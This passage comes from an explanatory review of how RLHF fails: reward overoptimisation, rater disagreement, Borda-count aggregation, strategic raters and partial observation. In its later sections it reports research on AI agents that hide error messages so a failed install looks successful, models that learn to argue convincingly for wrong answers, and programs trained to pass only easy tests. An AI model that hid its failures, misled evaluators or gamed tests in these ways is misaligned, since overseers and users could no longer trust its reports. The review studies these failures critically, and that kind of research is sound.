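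Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Their theory treats the utilities of different outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under that assumption, moving K nats from the starting policy can raise average utility by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons also involve at most 2M outputs, the best of which is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above average. The smaller limit applies, so a developer should let the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Returns diminish quickly because going from 1,000 comparisons to a million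 increases √(ln M) by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, ln M for 99.0%, and M for 57.1%. The first two are so close that the exact formula for that proxy is still open. They chose among, or reweighted, 8,192 stored answers to each of 128 prompts, without training any policies.

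In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for reward hacking on individual prompts, which averages can hide. He compared successive checkpoints of small, GPT-2-scale policies and counted a case as reward hacking if the proxy score of the answer to a prompt rose while an AI judge's rating fell. Under the most aggressive training, this happened in 37 of 256 cases (14.45%). In 3 of 12 training settings, reward hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the averages.

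These counts are weak evidence that the policy was exploiting the proxy. In the same 256 cases, both scores rose 26 times, both fell 27 times, and the proxy fell while the rating rose 30 times. If the two scores fluctuated independently, the four counts would be roughly this similar. Abahana also trained a classifier to predict hacking. It caught 79% of the cases in its test data, but only one in six of its warnings was correct, and some of the test prompts had appeared in its training data.

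### Random errors and raters who disagree

Researchers have since used gold models to test many remedies, including ensembles of reward models. An important limit of this design is that the gold model is a fixed scorer, which gives an output the same score whoever the output is for. OpenAI trained it on the pooled choices of InstructGPT's raters, so the raters' disagreements had already been reduced to a single score before the experiment began. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between raters' labels and what people want. The gold model is also fallible. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy optimised hard enough against their gold model could hack it.

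Some experiments add errors to the labels. When *Behavior-Supported Regularization* introduced 15% label noise, the gold score fell for every training method tested. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The peak gold score still grew roughly as the square root of ln M, though the fit was slightly looser.

Random errors like these average out as data accumulates, whereas disagreement caused by hidden context does not.

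Real datasets probably contain a mixture. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%. It also notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, while most methods for correcting noise assume a uniform error rate. Some of the labels it counts as wrong may come from raters who wanted something else.

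None of these experiments isolates the effect of hidden context on the overoptimisation curve. A test would use two gold models that score responses differently, draw each label from one of them without recording which, and plot both gold scores as optimisation proceeds. A control run would use one gold model and reverse labels at random until the overall rate of disagreement was the same. If either gold score in the test peaked earlier or fell further than in the control, the missing information about the rater would explain the difference.

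## A college-advice assistant trained mostly by wealthy students

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary company whose AI assistant helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful, and whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. Most students then have slightly less to read, but some poorer students never find out how they could pay for college.

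The example is hypothetical but small enough to calculate by hand. Unlike experiments with a single gold model, it includes people who want different things.

### Utility that depends on the rater

Siththaranjan and colleagues write a rater's utility as u(a, z), where a is the output and z is the hidden context. Each comparison comes with its own z, drawn at random. The rater picks whichever output has the higher utility given that z, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. The reward model never receives z, so even unlimited comparisons reveal only an average:

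P(A over B) = share of cases in which u(A, z) > u(B, z), with ties counting as half

In the college example, z is family income. If a student mentioned it in her prompt, it would no longer be hidden, and the reward model could learn to score the same paragraph differently for her.

Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources of hidden context:

- *Partial observability*: the rater knows something that the reward model doesn't, such as the day of the week. (This is the reverse of partial observation, in which the rater is the one who can't see.)
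- *Multiple objectives*: developers pool comparisons made under different instructions. A public dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness.
- *Diverse preferences*: different raters want different things.
- *Irrationality and noise*: z is the random error in a rater's judgement at that moment.

### What optimisation does to the grant information

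Suppose that 80% of students are wealthier and that reading about the grant is worth −1 to each of them and +20 to each of the others. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. These utilities are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The information is worth 3.2 on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons. With two outputs, the Bradley-Terry model can match the win rate exactly, so the information scores ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out.

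The table shows what happens when the starting policy includes the information half the time.

| β | Chance of including it | Average proxy reward | Utility, wealthier students | Utility, poorer students | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | −0.69 | −0.5 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.28 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | −0.08 | −0.06 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in a million | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

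In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Here mean utility falls from the start, because there are only two outputs and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. A stronger KL penalty makes the fall smaller, but no value of β does better than leaving the policy unchanged.

The raters in this example are the users, so an unrepresentative sample does not explain the bad result. That would be a separate fault, which the company could correct by giving more weight to poorer students' choices until the raters matched the users. Including the information raises mean utility whenever more than 1 student in 21 (4.8%) is poor, but its score is positive only when more than half are, so between those two figures the score has the wrong sign. The size of the benefit makes no difference to the score, which would still be −1.39 if the grant were worth 2,000 to each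 poorer student.

This last point depends on students always choosing what is better for them. Suppose instead that each student's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities. Wealthier students would then pick the information 27% of the time, its overall win rate would rise to 41.5%, and its score would be −0.34. If reading about it lowered their utility by only 0.1, they would choose almost at random, and the information would win 58% of comparisons. People's inconsistency therefore reveals something about how much they care, though not always enough to get the right answer.

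### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With three or more outputs, a single set of scores usually can't match every win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that the fitting procedure compromises by ranking outputs according to their *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others.

Suppose raters compare every pair equally often. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each output A,

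sum of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = sum of P(A over C)

where σ is the logistic function and both sums run over all the other outputs C. The left side is the number of rivals that the model expects A to beat, and the right side is the number it beats on average in the data.

Adding a half to each side, as if A had also tied with itself, turns the left side into S(r(A)), where S(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(C)) over every output C, including A. S is the same function for all outputs, and it increases with t. So one output scores higher than another exactly when it has more wins in the data, which means a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also cover the case in which developers add a small penalty for large scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to S, so the order doesn't change.

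In an equivalent formula (their Proposition 3.5), each rater's contribution to an output's Borda count is the share of outputs that the rater ranks below it. The scores leave out the utilities themselves, so an answer at the top of two raters' rankings gets the same credit from both, even if one of them needs it badly and the other barely prefers it.

### When the order is right, and when it can't be

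Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Theorem 3.2 concerns the gap between an output's utility in a particular case and its mean utility. If these gaps are independent across outputs and have the same distribution, then under a mild further condition the learned scores rank outputs by mean utility. Slips of attention might well produce gaps like this, but family income doesn't, because the gap for leaving out the grant information is always 0, while the gap for including it is −4.2 for most students and +16.8 for the rest.

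Even rater error may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many recorded choices are not preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled view.

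The grant example might suggest that the trouble is simply majority rule, and that the scores are right whenever most raters prefer the better output. Proposition 3.3 shows otherwise, with this example:

| Output | Utility | Mean utility | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

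A has the highest mean utility and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. But B beats C 90% to 10%, and that larger margin gives B the highest score. If C were removed, A would score highest.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose output A is worth 0 to everyone, and output B is worth 3 to half of raters and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. If B were instead worth 1 and −3 to the two halves, its mean would be −1. Raters split evenly between A and B in both cases, so the data are identical, but B is better on average in the first case and A is in the second. Theorem 3.4 states that mean utility is not *identifiable* from such comparisons, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to raters who choose probabilistically, including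 those who follow a Bradley-Terry model.

One response is to ask raters to give each output a numerical score instead of choosing between outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if developers fitted these scores by ordinary least squares, the fitted values would converge on mean utility. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also argues for collecting this kind of feedback. It proves that no algorithm given only which output won can always select the best model. For instance, winning on a critical medical question might matter far more than winning on a trivial one, and the choices alone don't record that.

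### The effect of which pairs raters see

Theorem 3.1 assumes that raters compare all pairs of answers equally often. In practice, raters see whatever answers the developers' models tend to produce. Shirali and colleagues show that a version of the theorem still holds if the developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same source, but wins against common answers then count for more. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the raters saw.

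They give an example with two equally common types of rater. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest mean value, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the outputs that raters see, the second also gets the highest score. If the third makes up 4%, the first gets the highest score instead, although nobody's preferences have changed.

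To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 survey questions from the US pollster Pew Research Center. They treated the possible answers as outputs and estimated each political group's utilities from its responses. For 306 of the questions (20%), some change in how often each option appeared would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would alter the winner. In half the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the probability between options was enough. The 20% can't be read as a failure rate for RLHF, because the outputs were survey options rather than chatbot answers and the utilities were model estimates.

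Even the weighted version can fail if the pairs are not independent draws, for example because developers always match one model's outputs against another's. The function S then differs from output to output, so the proof no longer works. The number of raters per pair may matter too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that when only one rater labels each pair, RLHF respects pairwise majorities, which Borda count doesn't always do.

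### Should strength of preference count?

Mean utility may not be the right standard. Adding up utilities assumes that one student's +20 and another's −1 are on the same scale, which comparisons can't establish. In a Bradley-Terry model, the unit of utility comes from how consistently a person chooses, so a student who is merely decisive would look like one who cares a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A small group that felt strongly enough about a political topic could outweigh everyone else.

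Borda count avoids this by limiting how much any one rater can contribute. It also suits the data, because it can be computed from pairwise win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among voting rules that award points by position in each voter's ranking, it is essentially the only rule with this property. Counting first choices, for example, requires each rater's favorite option, which pairwise win rates don't record. Some rules of other kinds can also use win rates, such as Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an option beats by a majority. With only two outputs, though, Copeland's rule also follows the majority and would leave out the grant.

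*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count favours consensus options, though it can miss an option that beats every other head to head, as it missed A in the table. That miss is defensible because B is worth at least 1 to everyone, while A is worth nothing to 40% of raters.

Shirali and colleagues are less sympathetic to compromise. In another of their examples, everyone values medium-length summaries at 1. A third of raters value long summaries at 4, another third value short ones at 4, and all other values are zero, so the last third mildly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. The effect is tiny. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, and at β = 0.1 the chance of producing one rises only from 33% to 36%.

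Shirali and colleagues defend the mean on technical grounds. Adding a constant to all of one rater's utilities changes none of her choices, but it can change the result of a rule such as "help whoever is worst off." They prove that weighted averages are essentially the only rules unaffected by these arbitrary additions. The proof doesn't determine the weights, and they accept that choosing them is a social and political question. A policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people. The grant example is easy to judge because almost any such weighting would favor including the information.

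### Raters who gain by misreporting

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward dishonest voters. A student choosing between two options can't do better than choose honestly, but with three she can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. Suppose an answer can open with essay tips, the grant or a list of college mascots, and that 60% of students rank them in that order while 40% put the grant first, then essay tips, then mascots.

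| Opening | Average share of votes won, honest raters | Average share of votes won, 40% misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 80% | 60% |
| Grant | 70% | 70% |
| Mascots | 0% | 20% |

In the last column, the 40% falsely claim to prefer mascots to essay tips. Nobody wants to read about mascots, but the false claim makes essay tips rank below the grant.

Adding up raters' utilities doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters, each of whom cares about one quality of an answer. A balanced answer has half a unit of each quality, and another answer has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins, 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality, the balanced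 answer's total drops to 0.5 and the other answer wins. The dishonest rater's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something no rater cares about. They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

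The proposed remedy still leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward to each rater, takes the median rater's weight on each feature of an output, and uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. A rater who exaggerates can't move the median far, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. The guarantee requires rewards that are linear in known features and policies that can vary each feature independently.

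Using the median also brings back the original problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy as raters are added, but the proof relies on the median preference approaching the mean. In the college example the median is −1 and the mean is 3.2, so a median rule would leave out the grant. The method can't tell a student who needs the grant from one who is pretending to, so making it resist exaggeration here also makes it less responsive to the strong needs of a minority.

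*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies *random dictatorship*, in which the system follows one rater chosen by lot. No rater can gain by lying under this rule, and the assistant would mention the grant 20% of the time, for a mean utility of 0.64. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Their results are theorems and give no evidence of how often raters misreport. Contractors hired to rate a product they will never use have little reason to misreport, but customers rating an assistant they rely on have more.

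### How much average utility can be lost

Theorem 3.4 shows that developers can't always find the output with the highest mean utility, but it doesn't establish how much utility might be lost. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

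They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(γ(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter γ measures how sharply raters distinguish between outputs. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the KL coefficient.) If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) · (1 + exp(−γ)) / (1 − exp(−γ))

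The proof uses a population much like the college students. With γ set to 5, for example, about 20% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special output at 0 and every other output at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but because the logistic curve flattens out, its choices depart from 50% only four times as far. The two groups therefore cancel out, and choices between any two outputs split evenly. The special output is worth 0.20 on average, about two and a half times the 0.08 average of each other output, but the data don't distinguish it from the others.

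Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Borda count, which RLHF follows when there is no KL penalty, is at most the square of this expression. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves an upper bound of twice the expression, under an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to full rankings.

| γ | Unavoidable distortion | Limit for Borda count (2025) | Limit for Borda count (2026) |
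|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer limit improves on the older one only when raters are fairly decisive. For large γ it is close to the best possible, since Gölz and colleagues had already shown that Borda count's distortion can be about γ. When raters are noisy, with γ near 1, the distortion is small.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Suppose raters nearly always compare outputs A and B with a third output, C, which the starting policy almost never produces. The fitted scores then capture comparisons with C well but the comparison between A and B badly. As a result, B, which only a tiny minority likes, can score higher than A, which most people find slightly useful. The policy can't move far enough to produce C often, so training puts nearly all the probability on B. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially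 with γ. But the construction requires a large mismatch between what raters compare and what the policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists a reply to the pessimistic conclusion, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

Gölz and colleagues recommend an alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without that limit. It wouldn't help the poorer students, though, because answers that leave out the grant win 80% of comparisons, so Nash learning would leave it out too.

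### Recording who made each choice

Even a little information about raters helps. Shirali and colleagues show that if developers know which pairs of choices came from the same person, they can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct the fitted policy. If one rater of each type judges every pair, developers can do better by training only on the pairs where all types agree. The odds that everyone picks A rather than B are the product of the individual odds. Each person's odds are the exponential of the difference in utility between A and B, so multiplying the odds adds these differences. The unanimous choices therefore depend on the sum of utilities, which is what developers want.

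This wastes a lot of data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no training loss of the kind they study can use the disagreements and still reliably find the best policy. The method also needs raters who are somewhat inconsistent. If students always chose what was better for them, the two income groups would never agree about the grant, and there would be nothing to train on.

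Shirali and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types of rater: one preferred long texts, one short and one medium-length. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the trained policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical, if developers can identify the types.

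Averaging is necessary only if everyone must receive the same answer. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that can respond differently to users in different, possibly overlapping groups. The policy meets Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite output and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The researchers tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

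A college assistant that told only the poorer students about the grant would achieve a mean utility of 4, compared with 3.2 if it told everyone. But the company would have to know which students were poorer, both when it collected their choices and when it answered their questions.

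## An assistant whose raters cannot see its errors

When an AI agent installs software, it runs commands, and the user sees little beyond a log of the results. If the agent discards a command's error messages, the log won't show that the installation failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to study RLHF under partial observation. The rater lacks facts about the output, so the reward model learns her mistakes along with her wishes. This differs from the college example, where the reward model lacked a fact about the rater.

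### What an empty log is worth

Lang and colleagues give the rater a *belief*, which is the probability she assigns to each possible course of events after seeing the log. Each course of events has a *return*, the total reward over the whole task, and the true return is the true utility of what the agent did. The rater can't see the true return, so she values a log at its *apparent return*, the average return of the courses of events that could have produced it, weighted by her belief. She then chooses between logs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model as if she had seen everything. If each event always produces the same log entry, the reward model therefore learns the apparent return from unlimited comparisons, up to an added constant.

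Suppose a clean install has a return of 1, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. (These numbers are simpler than the paper's.) A clean install and a hidden failure both leave the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log thinks success is 80% likely, so the rater expects a return of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate from −1 to 0.4 but lowers the true return from −1 to −2.

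The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return falls short, again with a minimum of zero. The rater overestimates the return of a hidden failure by 2.4. She underestimates the return of a clean install by 0.6 because she isn't sure it worked.

Now suppose half of all attempts fail, and the agent can also write a long log that proves success. Users dislike reading long logs, so a success reported this way is worth only 0.8. The table gives averages over successes and failures.

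| Logging | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors only | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hide errors | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Report everything | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting errors only is the best of the three but looks the worst. A KL penalty limits the damage only if its weight β is large. If the starting policy hides errors 1% of the time and otherwise reports errors only, training raises that rate to 2% at β = 1 and to 92% at β = 0.1.

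### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true return.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent return.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return.

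Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and reporting everything is overjustification. RLHF would lead to overjustification if the agent could not hide errors but the rater still suspected it of hiding them. Giving people information is usually good, but its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

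Neither definition mentions intention. The policy needs no model of the rater, since training reinforces whatever happens to look good to her.

A more sceptical rater would not solve the problem. If she thinks success has probability b when the log is empty, she values an empty log at 3b − 2. The agent then learns to hide errors if b is above 63% and to report everything if b is below that. It does not learn to report only errors at any value of b. Accurate beliefs don't help for long, either. If the agent only ever reported errors, an empty log would always mean success, and a rater who noticed this would trust empty logs completely, which is when the agent gains most from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that the apparent and true returns of a policy are equal if the rater knows exactly which policy she is judging and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic.

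In the paper's version, the agent installs a driver and can then try to install a package called CUDA. A successful CUDA install always appears in the log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either didn't try to install it or failed and hid the failure. A failure carries a penalty of 5, and hiding it adds a further penalty of r. When CUDA is worth attempting, RLHF trains the agent to hide failures unless the rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% when r = 1. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but RLHF never trains it to do so, however the rater interprets a log that doesn't mention CUDA.

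In some cases, no pattern of choices by the rater would lead to the right policy. Suppose two outcomes look identical to the rater, so they must get the same score. The best action usually leads to the better of the two but occasionally to a third outcome that looks different, while another action always leads to the worse one. If the shared score is higher than the third outcome's, training favours the reliable action over the best one. If it is lower, training favours going straight to the third outcome.

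### Why at least one of the two must occur

Theorem 4.5 in the paper assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same event always produces the same log entry. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal under RLHF's objective but not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that isn't optimal under that objective.

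The argument is short. For any policy, averaging over everything that might happen gives

overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent return − true return

RLHF selects a policy with a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the difference, apparent return minus true return, is larger for the selected policy. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the selected policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

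Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluation overrates it, relative to the best policy, by at least as much as the true return it loses. In the table, hiding errors instead of reporting them shifts the evaluation error by 1.2 in the agent's favour and loses 0.5 of true return.

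The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It classifies the ways RLHF can go wrong under partial observation, but it doesn't predict how often that will happen or how much harm will follow. It also assumes complete optimisation and a rater who calculates averages over everything that might have happened, which Lang and colleagues concede is unrealistic. And a misleading policy isn't always a bad one, since in another of their examples the truly best policy looks better than it is.

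### If the rater's beliefs are known

Ordinary RLHF wrongly assumes the rater saw everything, which is part of the problem. Lang and colleagues ask what developers could learn if they knew her beliefs exactly. They could infer the apparent return of every log, up to a constant, from her choices. Each apparent return is a known mixture of true returns, so they would then have to undo the mixing to recover the true returns.

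This isn't always possible. In the simple example, they would learn that 0.8 times the value of a clean install plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure equals 0.4. The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy this, but so do 0 and 2, which would make a hidden failure the best outcome. Theorem 5.2 shows that, apart from the constant, the choices leave open exactly those changes to the returns that keep the apparent return of every log the same and could come from giving each state of the world a fixed reward. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the true return is identifiable.

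The second condition can remove the ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, installing Python is worth 1, and adding the NumPy package is worth 5 more if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Failures always appear in the log, but a quiet success looks the same as not trying. The rater sees failed NumPy attempts both with and without Python, so her choices show what Python is worth by itself, which is also the value of stopping after Python. Subtracting this from the mixture of the two cases that look the same gives the value of a quiet success.

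Lang and colleagues tested the correction in small simulations of both examples. The learner received the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities. They set the extra penalty for hiding a failure, or for a long log of a successful install, at 1. The true returns in brackets follow from the paper's rewards.

| Package and chance of success | Rater's reading of silence | Ordinary RLHF learns to | Corrected RLHF learns to |
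|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hide errors (3) | hide errors (3) |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | try, showing errors (−2.5) | stop after the driver (1) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | stop after Python (1) | install quietly (3) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | install with a long log (2.5) | install quietly (3) |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, and the correction found the best policy in three. In the first row, the best policy was to show errors, which would have earned 3.5. The correction missed it because a successful CUDA install produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so a reward function that fits the raters' choices can overvalue success with errors suppressed. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck, so only the two NumPy results show the method working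 as intended.

Real developers could only estimate a rater's beliefs. By Theorem 5.4, if there is no ambiguity and the estimate is close enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in the beliefs, but the multiplier can be large. In the last row of the table, the rater gives a quiet success only a 10% chance, so silence looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. If the developers assumed 20%, they would infer that Python with a quiet NumPy install was worth 3.5 instead of 6, which is low enough for the agent to go back to writing long logs. In the row above, assuming 80% when the rater believes 90% is also a ten-point mistake, but it would give 6.6 and do no harm.

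People don't hold beliefs about every state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a theory for doing this. Its guarantee requires a model of beliefs broad enough to cover the rater's real ones. Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet this requirement because it assumes that the rater's beliefs about the features are true. Developers could also avoid modelling beliefs by paying for some evaluations in which raters see everything and combining them with cheaper ones in which raters see only part.

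### Evaluators with three minutes, or ten

A rater can have access to everything and still lack the time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would make a model's mistakes harder for such raters to catch. They used two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve given problems.

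Wen and colleagues trained the first model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers judged answers and 10 students judged programs, without knowing which outputs came from before RLHF and which from after. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

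| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training the models hardly made their outputs correct more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs than they had before the models were trained, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

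This no longer looks like good evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the stories. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. A model in that position can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the chat-preference reward, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

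They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but their control run makes this less certain. That run used the newer model but truncated the stories again. Accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't reproduce the original failure.

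Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result may be more reliable, although the training code had cut off roughly a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a deliberate part of a realistic evaluation. That defence is partly persuasive for the reward model, since busy raters don't read the whole story. It is much less persuasive for the policy, because partial observation is a problem when the system knows something that the rater doesn't, and here neither had read the story. The experiment shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the system lacks the information to answer correctly. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in well-built training, and Wen and colleagues did not mention the missing text in their paper.

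Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that people have already been misled by deployed products trained on feedback from their own users, who are in a different position from hired raters.

### Later consequences and fuller records

Some facts don't exist yet when the rater chooses. A customer who rates a shopping assistant's advice at the end of the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) calls this *human misprediction* and proposes simulated hindsight as a remedy. It criticises Lang and colleagues' model for leaving out what happens to the user after the conversation ends. A complete log wouldn't help this customer, because it couldn't show whether she will regret the purchase.

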